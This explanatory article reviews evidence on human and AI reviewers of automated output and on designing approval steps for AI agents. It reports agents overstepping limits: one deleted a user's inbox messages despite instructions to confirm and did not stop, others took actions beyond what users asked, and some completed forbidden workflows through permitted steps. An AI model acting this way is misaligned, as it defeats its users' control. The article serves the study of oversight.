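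Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help either, nor did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Training that explained the two kinds of error did reduce one of them. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, against 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they overlooked just as many events. Skitka and colleagues (2000) published these findings in *Automation bias and errors*. The second crew member was a fairly weak check, because he or she also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and only the pilot could press the buttons. The researchers also did not record how much each person checked, so the crews may have failed for reasons other than shirking.

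In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to monitor an automatic controller that made 144 decisions, each of which they could verify by opening two readings. Some worked alone, and others believed that a partner was checking the same decisions and that only the team's result would count. Those working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, and those with a partner checked 85. Together, the two members of a pair checked 125 different decisions on average.

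A person working alone left 22 per cent of decisions unchecked, a person with a partner left 41 per cent, and a pair together left 13 per cent. Two independent people, each as diligent as someone working alone, would have left about 5 per cent. By these figures, shirking removed about half of the expected gain. The difference between pairs (125) and people working alone (112) was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small for this to prove that the second person added nothing. The hypothetical reviewers in the earlier calculation, who went from 10 to 30 per cent, relaxed more than these participants did.

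The effect grew even during a 48-minute task, which is a larger problem for anyone who relies on a second checker. People working alone checked slightly more as time went on, while people with partners checked slightly less.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two further experiments of this type. People who shared the task found 25 per cent fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than individuals. When the experimenters told participants to expect feedback on their own performance, those sharing the task worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs did better.

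Other results favour double checking. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to search 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E among Fs. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, and nobody reduced their effort. Single inspectors found 40 per cent of the targets and pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 65 per cent expected from two single inspectors working independently.

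In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner but were made by a script. The script marked every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors spent 8.9, but second inspectors were not significantly quicker than people working alone. In the last quarter, pairs still found 67 per cent of the targets, while single inspectors found 36 per cent.

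These results show where double checking works more than they contradict the chemical-plant experiments. Cymek's inspectors had one task, whereas the plant operators had three, and she suggests that people with a lighter workload have less reason to rely on a partner. Her experiments also removed most sources of common-cause failure, because both inspectors examined the original image and no faulty database or misleading summary could lead both into the same error. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about shirking, but little about β in an office where everybody reads the same file.

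Double checking can also increase false alarms. In the first experiment, pairs raised 3.0 on average and single inspectors 1.6. Cymek also reviews studies of real mammography. Some found that a second reader detected slightly more cancers, one found no difference, and another found that false alarms outweighed the gain. Where refusing a legitimate request does harm, an extra approver needs to catch enough bad requests to make up for the legitimate ones they block.

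People may check work less carefully when a machine has already checked it, as they may when a colleague has. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had participants inspect circuit boards for defects, and one group received boards that a robot had already inspected. According to The Psychologist, that group searched less attentively than people working alone, although its members believed they had taken responsibility for the task.

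### Testing whether approvers are independent

Most organisations have no measured value for β. They can still ask three questions about each approver.

An extra approver reduces β by checking information the others haven't used, such as by telephoning the customer or looking up the original record, but not by reading the same summary. The experts who reviewed the Mars Polar Lander all relied on the same description of its software, and the three people who approved Citibank's mistaken payment in 2020 all misunderstood the same program in the same way.

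If every approver's bonus depends on closing the deal, they all have the same incentive to overlook the same warning. The experiment with individual feedback suggests that incentives also affect shirking, since an approver who will personally hear about each miss has a reason not to leave the work to others.

Finally, an approver who cannot refuse adds no protection, because their miss rate is 100 per cent and multiplying by one leaves the combined miss rate unchanged. The controllers in Karlsruhe saw the collision coming but had no authority over the aircraft. The obstacle to refusing is often less formal than a lack of authority. Cymek reports that interview studies of drug checks in hospitals found that the people doing the second check tended to defer to authority and to skip the check under time pressure.

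A failure alone may not show whether reviewers shirked or relied on the same wrong information. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the reviewers missed the error partly because there were so many of them. But 100 conscientious reviewers would also have missed it if they had all compared the switches with the same wrong drawing. Using fewer reviewers or holding each one accountable can reduce shirking, but neither would correct the drawing.

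### A second AI model as the checker

Organisations can also use one AI model to check another. A second model does not get bored or assume that a colleague will do the work, so shirking in the human sense is less of a concern, but shared causes of error are a greater one. If both models receive the same customer record, a false entry can mislead both. Models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text. Training and instructions take the place of incentives. Developers may have trained both models to produce answers that people like, or the operator may have told both to keep the queue moving. The second model can block an action only if the software stops the action when the model objects.

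*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when both company and architecture differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved, and that models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. Buying the checker from a different company is therefore sensible, but it doesn't make the checker's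 errors independent of those of the model it checks.

The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not a value of β, because the protection from a chain of approvals depends on how often both are wrong. Newer models have also replaced the ones in these studies. An organisation can measure how often its own models fail together by collecting harmful requests that the first model approved and testing the second on them. Suppose each model misses 10 per cent of harmful requests overall. If the second also misses 10 per cent of the requests in this collection, the pair misses 1 per cent of all harmful requests. If it misses 60 per cent of the collection, the pair misses 6 per cent. The second model's overall miss rate is the same in both cases, so it would not reveal the difference.

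## Estimating what a human reviewer of automated output will miss

The protection a human approver gives depends on their miss rate, and so far that rate has been an invented round number. Real rates vary enormously with the job as well as the person doing it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why before most of the relevant experiments existed. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about process plants and flight decks, where designers saw the operator as unreliable and automated what they could. They left the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate, including watching the automation and taking over when it failed.

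Bainbridge doubted that anyone could monitor an automated system well. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but somebody has to notice when it stops working, and operators do not closely watch a system that has run acceptably for a long time. Managers can require operators to keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

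Bainbridge also saw a problem that more attention would not solve. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". An employee who approves the work of an AI system that knows more than they do is in much the same position.

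Later experiments support much of her argument, and they show several distinct ways for a miss rate to rise.

### Attention moves to other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people worked through four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. They did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel by hand, and watched for malfunctions that an automatic detection system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the system's failures than the others.

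When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. An organisation that tests its reviewers when they have nothing else to do will therefore underestimate what they miss when they review between phone calls. The result also does not show that a full-time reviewer would stay alert all day, since the sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge expected people to stay attentive.

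*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid on the kind of simulated flight that Skitka later used to test crews of two. According to Skitka's NASA report, 80 students each had to respond to 100 events, and half of the students had the same kind of fallible aid to help them watch their gauges and a map. The aid failed on 12 of the events.

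| Average per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | none given | 3.92 |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid got right | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Psychologists call the mistakes in the first row errors of omission and those in the second row errors of commission. Only one student with the aid made no errors of commission, and nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

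The students thought the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Since they followed it despite underrating it, too much trust does not explain their errors well. The students who made the most errors tended to be those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) found a similar separation between trust and checking with generative AI. Across six experiments, 1,370 participants read workplace scenarios and judged text written by an AI system. People who felt less accountable for checking were more complacent, but they were no more likely to believe that the AI knew better than they did. In one experiment, 279 people handled a refund request, and the AI's report left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. Feeling unaccountable was clearly linked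 to complacency only when the refund procedure was complicated and other urgent work was waiting. This fits the 1993 result, although these participants only read that they were busy.

### Rare errors are harder to find

A reviewer who does look can still miss an error because errors are rare. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues were the first visual cognition researchers to study this. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in their 2005 artificial baggage search, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target was cut from 50 to 1 per cent.

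The effect also occurs among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work, spread over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in ordinary work than in that session.

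Data on extremely rare items come from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of these searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff thinks searchers pick up how often each item occurs and give low priority to the rarest.

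Part of the effect may come from how people respond rather than how they search. People who answer "nothing here" hundreds of times get quicker at it, and sometimes answer before they have finished looking. An approver with a prominent "approve" button is likely to form the same habit. But all these experiments tested visual search, and reading a contract drafted by AI is a different task, so the percentages may not carry over.

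The effect is also hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short periods of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

The same paper gives the highest reported miss rates for radiologists and baggage screeners. These rates appear below with those calculated from the other experiments.

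| Who was looking, and for what | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Students watching gauges without an aid | 3% |
| Players looking for items that appear more than 1% of the time | 8% |
| Radiologists looking for cancers in screening work | up to 30% |
| Untrained people looking for rare targets in a laboratory | 40% or more in some studies |
| Students with an aid, for events it did not announce | 41% |
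| Students with an aid, for its wrong instructions | 65% |
| Players looking for items that appear less than 0.15% of the time | 73% |
| Airport baggage screeners | up to 95% |

Given this range, an organisation cannot use a miss rate from the literature in its calculations. It has to measure its own reviewers during their normal duties, planting errors about as often as real ones occur. A test in which half the items are wrong will make the reviewers look better than they are.

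### Skills fade without practice

An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. This operator will have to step in when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

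Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use. Those who have never run the plant by hand may never acquire it, since it develops only through practice and feedback. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

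The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies this argument to AI, using the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. It asks when the lawyer will lose the feel for a strategic omission, but does not measure this loss. The article draws on Anthropic's data on how people use AI, and acknowledges that Anthropic declines to predict wholesale loss of skill.

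Some evidence suggests that reviewers might not notice their loss of skill. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is mainly about language models that audit software, cites research on people who do knowledge work with AI. Those who received fluent assistance felt strongly that they understood, but they learned the least. Hour-long experiments can show lapses of attention but not the decay of a skill over years, so there is less evidence for Bainbridge's argument about skill than for the one about attention.

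### Disagreeing costs more than agreeing

Approving an item usually takes one click, but a reviewer who rejects it may have to explain why, find the right answer and hold up a colleague. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with favourable attitudes to AI also made fewer corrections.

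Accountability can discourage careless agreement by giving it consequences for the reviewer too. In one of Le and Kunz's experiments, 200 people checked four social media posts that an AI had written for a clothes shop. One post gave the wrong opening hours and another falsely offered free shipping. Half the participants learned that a manager would review their work and that they would have to justify it. The others only had to do a basic check. A similar experiment used 160 people who worked in retail.

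In Kunz and Le's study, people who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, and people who scored higher accepted more false posts, but feeling less accountable had no significant direct effect on accepting them. These results support a weaker claim than the one in their summary for other service researchers, which calls missing accountability the primary driver of complacency. The analysis also used participants' ratings of how accountable they felt, rather than the group to which the researchers had assigned them. People who take checking seriously may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case adding a manager's review would help less than the summary implies.

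What reviewers are accountable for may also affect what they miss. In a scenario about a warranty claim, complacency was less likely to lead participants to accept the AI's errors when they had to answer for the result instead of for following the procedure. Le and Kunz suggest that people who must only show that they followed the steps can mistake this for having checked. Approval chains often require only a signature to show that the steps were followed.

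### Experts, training and warnings

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems that both centre on attention. They concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

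In Skitka's later experiment, however, training reduced errors of commission, though not errors of omission. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, received advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0 per cent, and cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, at 3.9 per cent. Cadets differ from the public in more than training, and the experiment tested only errors of commission. Training may well make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but there is less reason to expect it to help them notice problems that the machine fails to flag.

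The European Union's AI Act relies partly on awareness to counter automation bias. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that design and working conditions also cause the bias, and that the duty falls on the provider although the bias arises in the organisation using the system. They add that bias would be hard to prove in a given case, because often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. Alberdi et al. (2009) had argued that the word "over-reliance" suggests a fault in the user's attitude, so organisations respond with training or new procedures, which leave some of the causes in place.

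### Reviewers who override good advice

People also reject machines that are right. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep the operators from switching it to manual. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made every decision and had to check the computer as well. False alarms are a common reason people ignore machines.

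Whatever made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice did not make them more willing to follow correct advice, so the two problems can be separate. An organisation therefore needs to know both the share of wrong items each reviewer lets through and the share of good items they block or spoil, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which counts both kinds of mistake, pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and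 accountability. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), on an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, repeats an earlier finding that a more accurate AI does not automatically make the human and AI together more accurate.

### When skipping the check makes sense

Checking takes time, and if errors are rare enough, that time is worth more than preventing them. A reviewer who skips a check may therefore be making a sensible choice about where to direct their attention, although most of this research treats a skipped check as a failure.

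A small calculation shows when. Let *p* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of errors that a check catches, *L* the loss from an error that gets through and *c* the cost of a check. Checking pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*)

Suppose a check costs $5 of the reviewer's time and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each missed error costs $2,000. The break-even error rate is 5 / (0.8 × 2,000), or 1 in 320.

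| AI's error rate | Expected saving from one check | Cost of the check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $32 | $5 | Yes |
| 1 in 320 | $5 | $5 | Break-even |
| 1 in 2,000 | $0.80 | $5 | No |

If the loss were $20 million instead of $2,000, checking would be worth the cost at any error rate above about 1 in 3.2 million. The rarity of errors therefore doesn't justify skipping checks on actions that could do enormous harm.

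Experiments suggest that people respond to how much effort checking takes. *Trusting the Tool* cites findings that explanations from an AI system can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Similarly, people in the annotation experiment corrected fewer errors when correction took more work.

This objection is right about many routine approvals, but it does not justify all the skipping researchers have observed, because reviewers do not usually bear the whole loss. If the reviewer in the example bears only a tenth of it, checking is worthwhile for them only if the error rate is above 1 in 32. At error rates between 1 in 32 and 1 in 320, the organisation benefits from the check but the reviewer has good reason to skip it.

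Any attention that the students in Skitka's study saved by neglecting the gauges did not improve their tracking, which was no better with the aid than without it. They also did not find the work any easier.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. Reviewers learn that rate by checking, so a reviewer who stops checking will not notice when an update or a new kind of customer raises it from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50. Even where checking every item is a waste, somebody has to check enough items to detect a change.

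### Why better AI can weaken review

As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and rare errors are harder for reviewers to spot. Reviewers have less reason to look for them and, if the AI now does work they used to do, less practice at that work.

Reviewers' disagreement with a model also becomes less informative when the model is more accurate than they are. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer roughly 65 per cent correctly, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94 per cent, according to the World Economic Forum's article. If their errors were independent, the model would be right in about eight of every nine cases where only one of them was. A sensible expert would learn to defer, even in the ninth case, where the expert was right. In practice, the same questions are probably hard for both. An approver may also have information that the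 model lacks, such as from a phone call with the customer, but without it the expert's second opinion adds little.

None of this means that the total number of errors must rise. The errors that get through are the AI's errors multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate, so the outcome depends on which changes faster. These are invented figures for 10,000 items:

| AI system | Errors it makes | Reviewer misses | Errors that get through |
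|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Twice as accurate | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| Ten times as accurate | 100 | 90% | 90 |

The second system is better than the first, but the organisation ends up with more errors. With the third, the reviewer catches almost nothing, yet the organisation has fewer than half as many errors as it started with. A reviewer cannot miss more than 100 per cent of errors, so one who began by missing 20 per cent can become at most five times worse. An AI that makes less than a fifth as many errors is therefore certain to reduce the number that get through.

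When targets became 50 times rarer in Wolfe's baggage search, the miss rate only quadrupled, so the number of missed targets fell by a factor of about 12. In the luggage game, however, an item that appears in 1 per cent of bags, and that players miss 8 per cent of the time, gets through 8 times in 10,000 bags, while one that appears in 0.15 per cent, and that they miss 73 per cent of the time, gets through 11 times. These figures are rough, because both miss rates are averages over many items, but they show that making a danger nearly seven times rarer may not reduce how often it gets through.

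An automated aid can reduce the number of errors and still increase the total harm, because the errors that remain may be more serious than the ones it prevents. The abstract of Skitka's 1999 paper states that students without the aid outperformed those with it, yet the students with the aid gave more correct responses over all 100 events. They made about 11.2 fewer errors on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about 6.2 more on the 12 where it failed. If every error was equally serious, the aid was a clear improvement. If an error on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on one of the other 88, the students would have done better without it.

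## Designing an approval step for AI systems and testing it

An organisation that wants a person to approve an AI system's actions has to decide which actions need approval, what the approver sees, how many requests one person handles, what happens when the approver refuses or doesn't answer, and what burden refusing places on that person. Each decision can raise or lower the miss rate. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI agents that write software, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

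### Which actions need approval

The usual approach is to sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, sorts actions in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may read files and edit those in the current project without asking, because the programmer can review and reverse the edits. Actions that could do more damage go through a further check.

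On this basis, few actions may need a person's approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 per cent of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible. However, an AI model made that estimate by judging each action without seeing the sequence it belonged to.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can produce a result its user has forbidden through steps that are each permitted. Someone who approves actions one at a time, without a record of the earlier ones, cannot notice this. When the researchers gave an automatic monitor such a record and let it block actions, the share of hostile test runs that ended in an unauthorised result fell from 43 to 5 per cent for one agent.

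The approval requirement also has to be part of the software that carries out the actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Yan also tested who should decide which actions need approval. In her experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

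| Arrangement | Requests each person handled | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person writes standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") | 10.9 | 40% |

The standing rules did worst because people avoided making decisions with them. People set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions referred to them. In the second arrangement the model referred all seven overreaching actions, so every one that went ahead had a person's approval. The figures probably overstate the harm, since some of the extra actions were welcome. For example, 88 per cent of the people who approved every action let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach.

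An organisation could instead let an automated check decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

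In the published counts, the automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. Requiring approval from both would have cut the miss rate only from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if their misses were independent. So small a reduction hardly justifies the interruption of a second approval.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer protecting a real project. The automated check also did less well on a small set of real cases, letting through 17 per cent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone further than the user intended. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems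 themselves. The experiment is a strong argument against asking a person to approve every routine command, but it does little to show that people shouldn't be asked about the few actions that could do serious damage.

### What the approver sees

A request for approval often shows a command rather than its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the file will do.

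Hossain and colleagues measured how much better people decide when a display shows them more information. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four displays and asked them to make 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the display contained | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
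| Also the exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The arrangement made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Stating the consequence also creates a new common cause of failure, because a monitor that gets it wrong will mislead everyone who reads it. Hossain and colleagues therefore linked each statement to the recorded events behind it, so that the approver could check it.

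A request can also state whether anyone could undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, recommends this because actions of the same type can differ greatly in how easy they are to recover from.

Another option is to ask for approval of a whole plan. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of requests to run a single command. A plan gives the approver something to judge, but the agent may not follow it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Approval should therefore lapse when the agent departs from the plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes an agent called Devin with two checkpoints,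 one for the plan and one for the finished code.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that approvers record their own view before they see the AI's answer, because people are more likely to agree with an answer they have already seen. An auditor can also compare this record with the final decision. However, the approver has to do much of the work again, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. The method suits a small number of decisions with a definite answer, such as a diagnosis. It is less suited to approving an agent's next command, because the approver has no answer to work out in advance, although they can write down beforehand what they would not allow.

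An easier measure is to withhold the agent's explanations from the reviewer. Anthropic's automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the check did worse. This evidence comes from an automated check, but a person who reads a fluent justification before looking at the action faces the same risk.

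### How many requests, and how much time

Suppose one reviewer receives 400 requests in a six-hour working day, which leaves 54 seconds for each. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees 0.4 harmful requests a day on average. If they miss 40 per cent of those, 0.16 get through each day, or about one every six working days.

Whether 54 seconds is enough to review a request depends on the work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time needed to review one properly and C is the reviewers' available time. If a proper review takes three minutes, 400 requests need 20 hours. A reviewer with six hours must either leave most of them unread or read each one badly. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on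 average.

Reviewers miss more dangerous commands as a session goes on. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17 per cent of them early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who spends 54 seconds on each request gets through 50 in 45 minutes.

Naito shows that hiring more reviewers only delays overload if the number of requests keeps growing at a compound rate. At 30 per cent growth a year, doubling the staff delays it by 2.6 years. He proposes capping the amount of work that enters review each period and holding the rest until later. The amount is measured by things a computer can count, such as pages and citations, so nobody has to judge an item to decide whether to admit it.

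The proposal is theoretical, and the simulation behind it uses assumed figures. Naito designed it for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit as much as they like. He acknowledges that it delays people with legitimate business. But a company that runs its own agents has an easier task, because it can stop them from starting new work while the review queue is full.

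The alternative is to send fewer requests to a person. Suppose an automated check picks 100 of the 400 requests for the reviewer and allows the other 300. The reviewer then has 3 minutes 36 seconds for each. Suppose this extra time halves the miss rate to 20 per cent. If 5 per cent of the harmful requests are among the 300, then 24 per cent of all harmful requests get through (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20), or about one every ten working days instead of every six. This arrangement lets fewer harmful requests through as long as the check misses less than a quarter of them. Harmful requests would also be almost four times as common among those the reviewer sees, which should make them easier to catch.

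### The Swedish mammography trial

A medical trial used AI to direct human attention in this way. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women who attended breast screening in Sweden in 2021 and 2022. A random half received standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the others, an AI system first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI system's findings to help them.

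| | Two readers for every image | Readings directed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists did 44 per cent less reading in the AI group. Removing the second reader from most images coincided with a fall in the miss rate from 26 to 20 per cent, with no increase in false alarms.

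The trial's result is compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall in cancers between screenings to an 18 per cent rise, though the news site ecancer presents it as a 12 per cent reduction. The researchers set out to show that AI-directed screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, and they did. The trial's published analyses did not cover deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

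The trial also can't show whether the gain came from directing the readings or from the AI system's help in reading them, because the AI group had both. Because every image still had at least one human reader, the result supports a chain in which the AI system is used to set how much human attention each case gets, but not one that removes people from the low-risk cases.

### Keeping reviewers able to judge

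Doctors who do better with AI may become worse at working without it. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their hospitals adopted it, and in 22.4 per cent after they had used it routinely. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain the fall, but Bainbridge's argument that skills fade has lacked this kind of evidence.

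Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer." They extend Bainbridge's argument to people who delegate work to agents, and add that constant requests for approval wear down their attention. Developers may then treat the resulting approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. That training would favour agents that produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would weaken the reviewers further.

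The evidence for the first part of this argument comes from studies of automation and a growing number of users' own accounts. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and the user has to keep up with its plan as it unfolds.

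Anthropic's usage data suggest that people adapt how they supervise an AI agent as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had changed how they supervised the agent rather than given up supervising it.

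That is plausible, but the data don't show that the interruptions prevented harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Interrupting also can't replace approval for an irreversible action, because the action may be finished before anyone reacts.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. If their account is right, reviewers' schedules need to include these, because tired people are poor judges of how attentive they are.

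### Silence and refusal

If nobody answers an approval request, the software can drop the action, carry it out, keep waiting or ask someone else. For most actions, it should treat no answer as a refusal. When Claude Code runs with nobody present and its automated check keeps blocking actions, the software ends the process. Yan's software sends an action to the user when it has no rule for the action or can't classify it confidently.

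This default can block legitimate work. When Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor incomplete records and had it block whatever it couldn't assess, one agent completed 77 per cent of its legitimate tasks, compared with 87 per cent without any blocking. Waiting can also be more dangerous than acting. If an agent asks to disconnect a computer that an intruder is using, an hour's delay could do more damage than a mistaken disconnection. For each type of action, the organisation should compare the harm from waiting with the harm from a mistaken approval and set the default beforehand. Where both are serious, an unanswered request should go to a second person after a fixed time.

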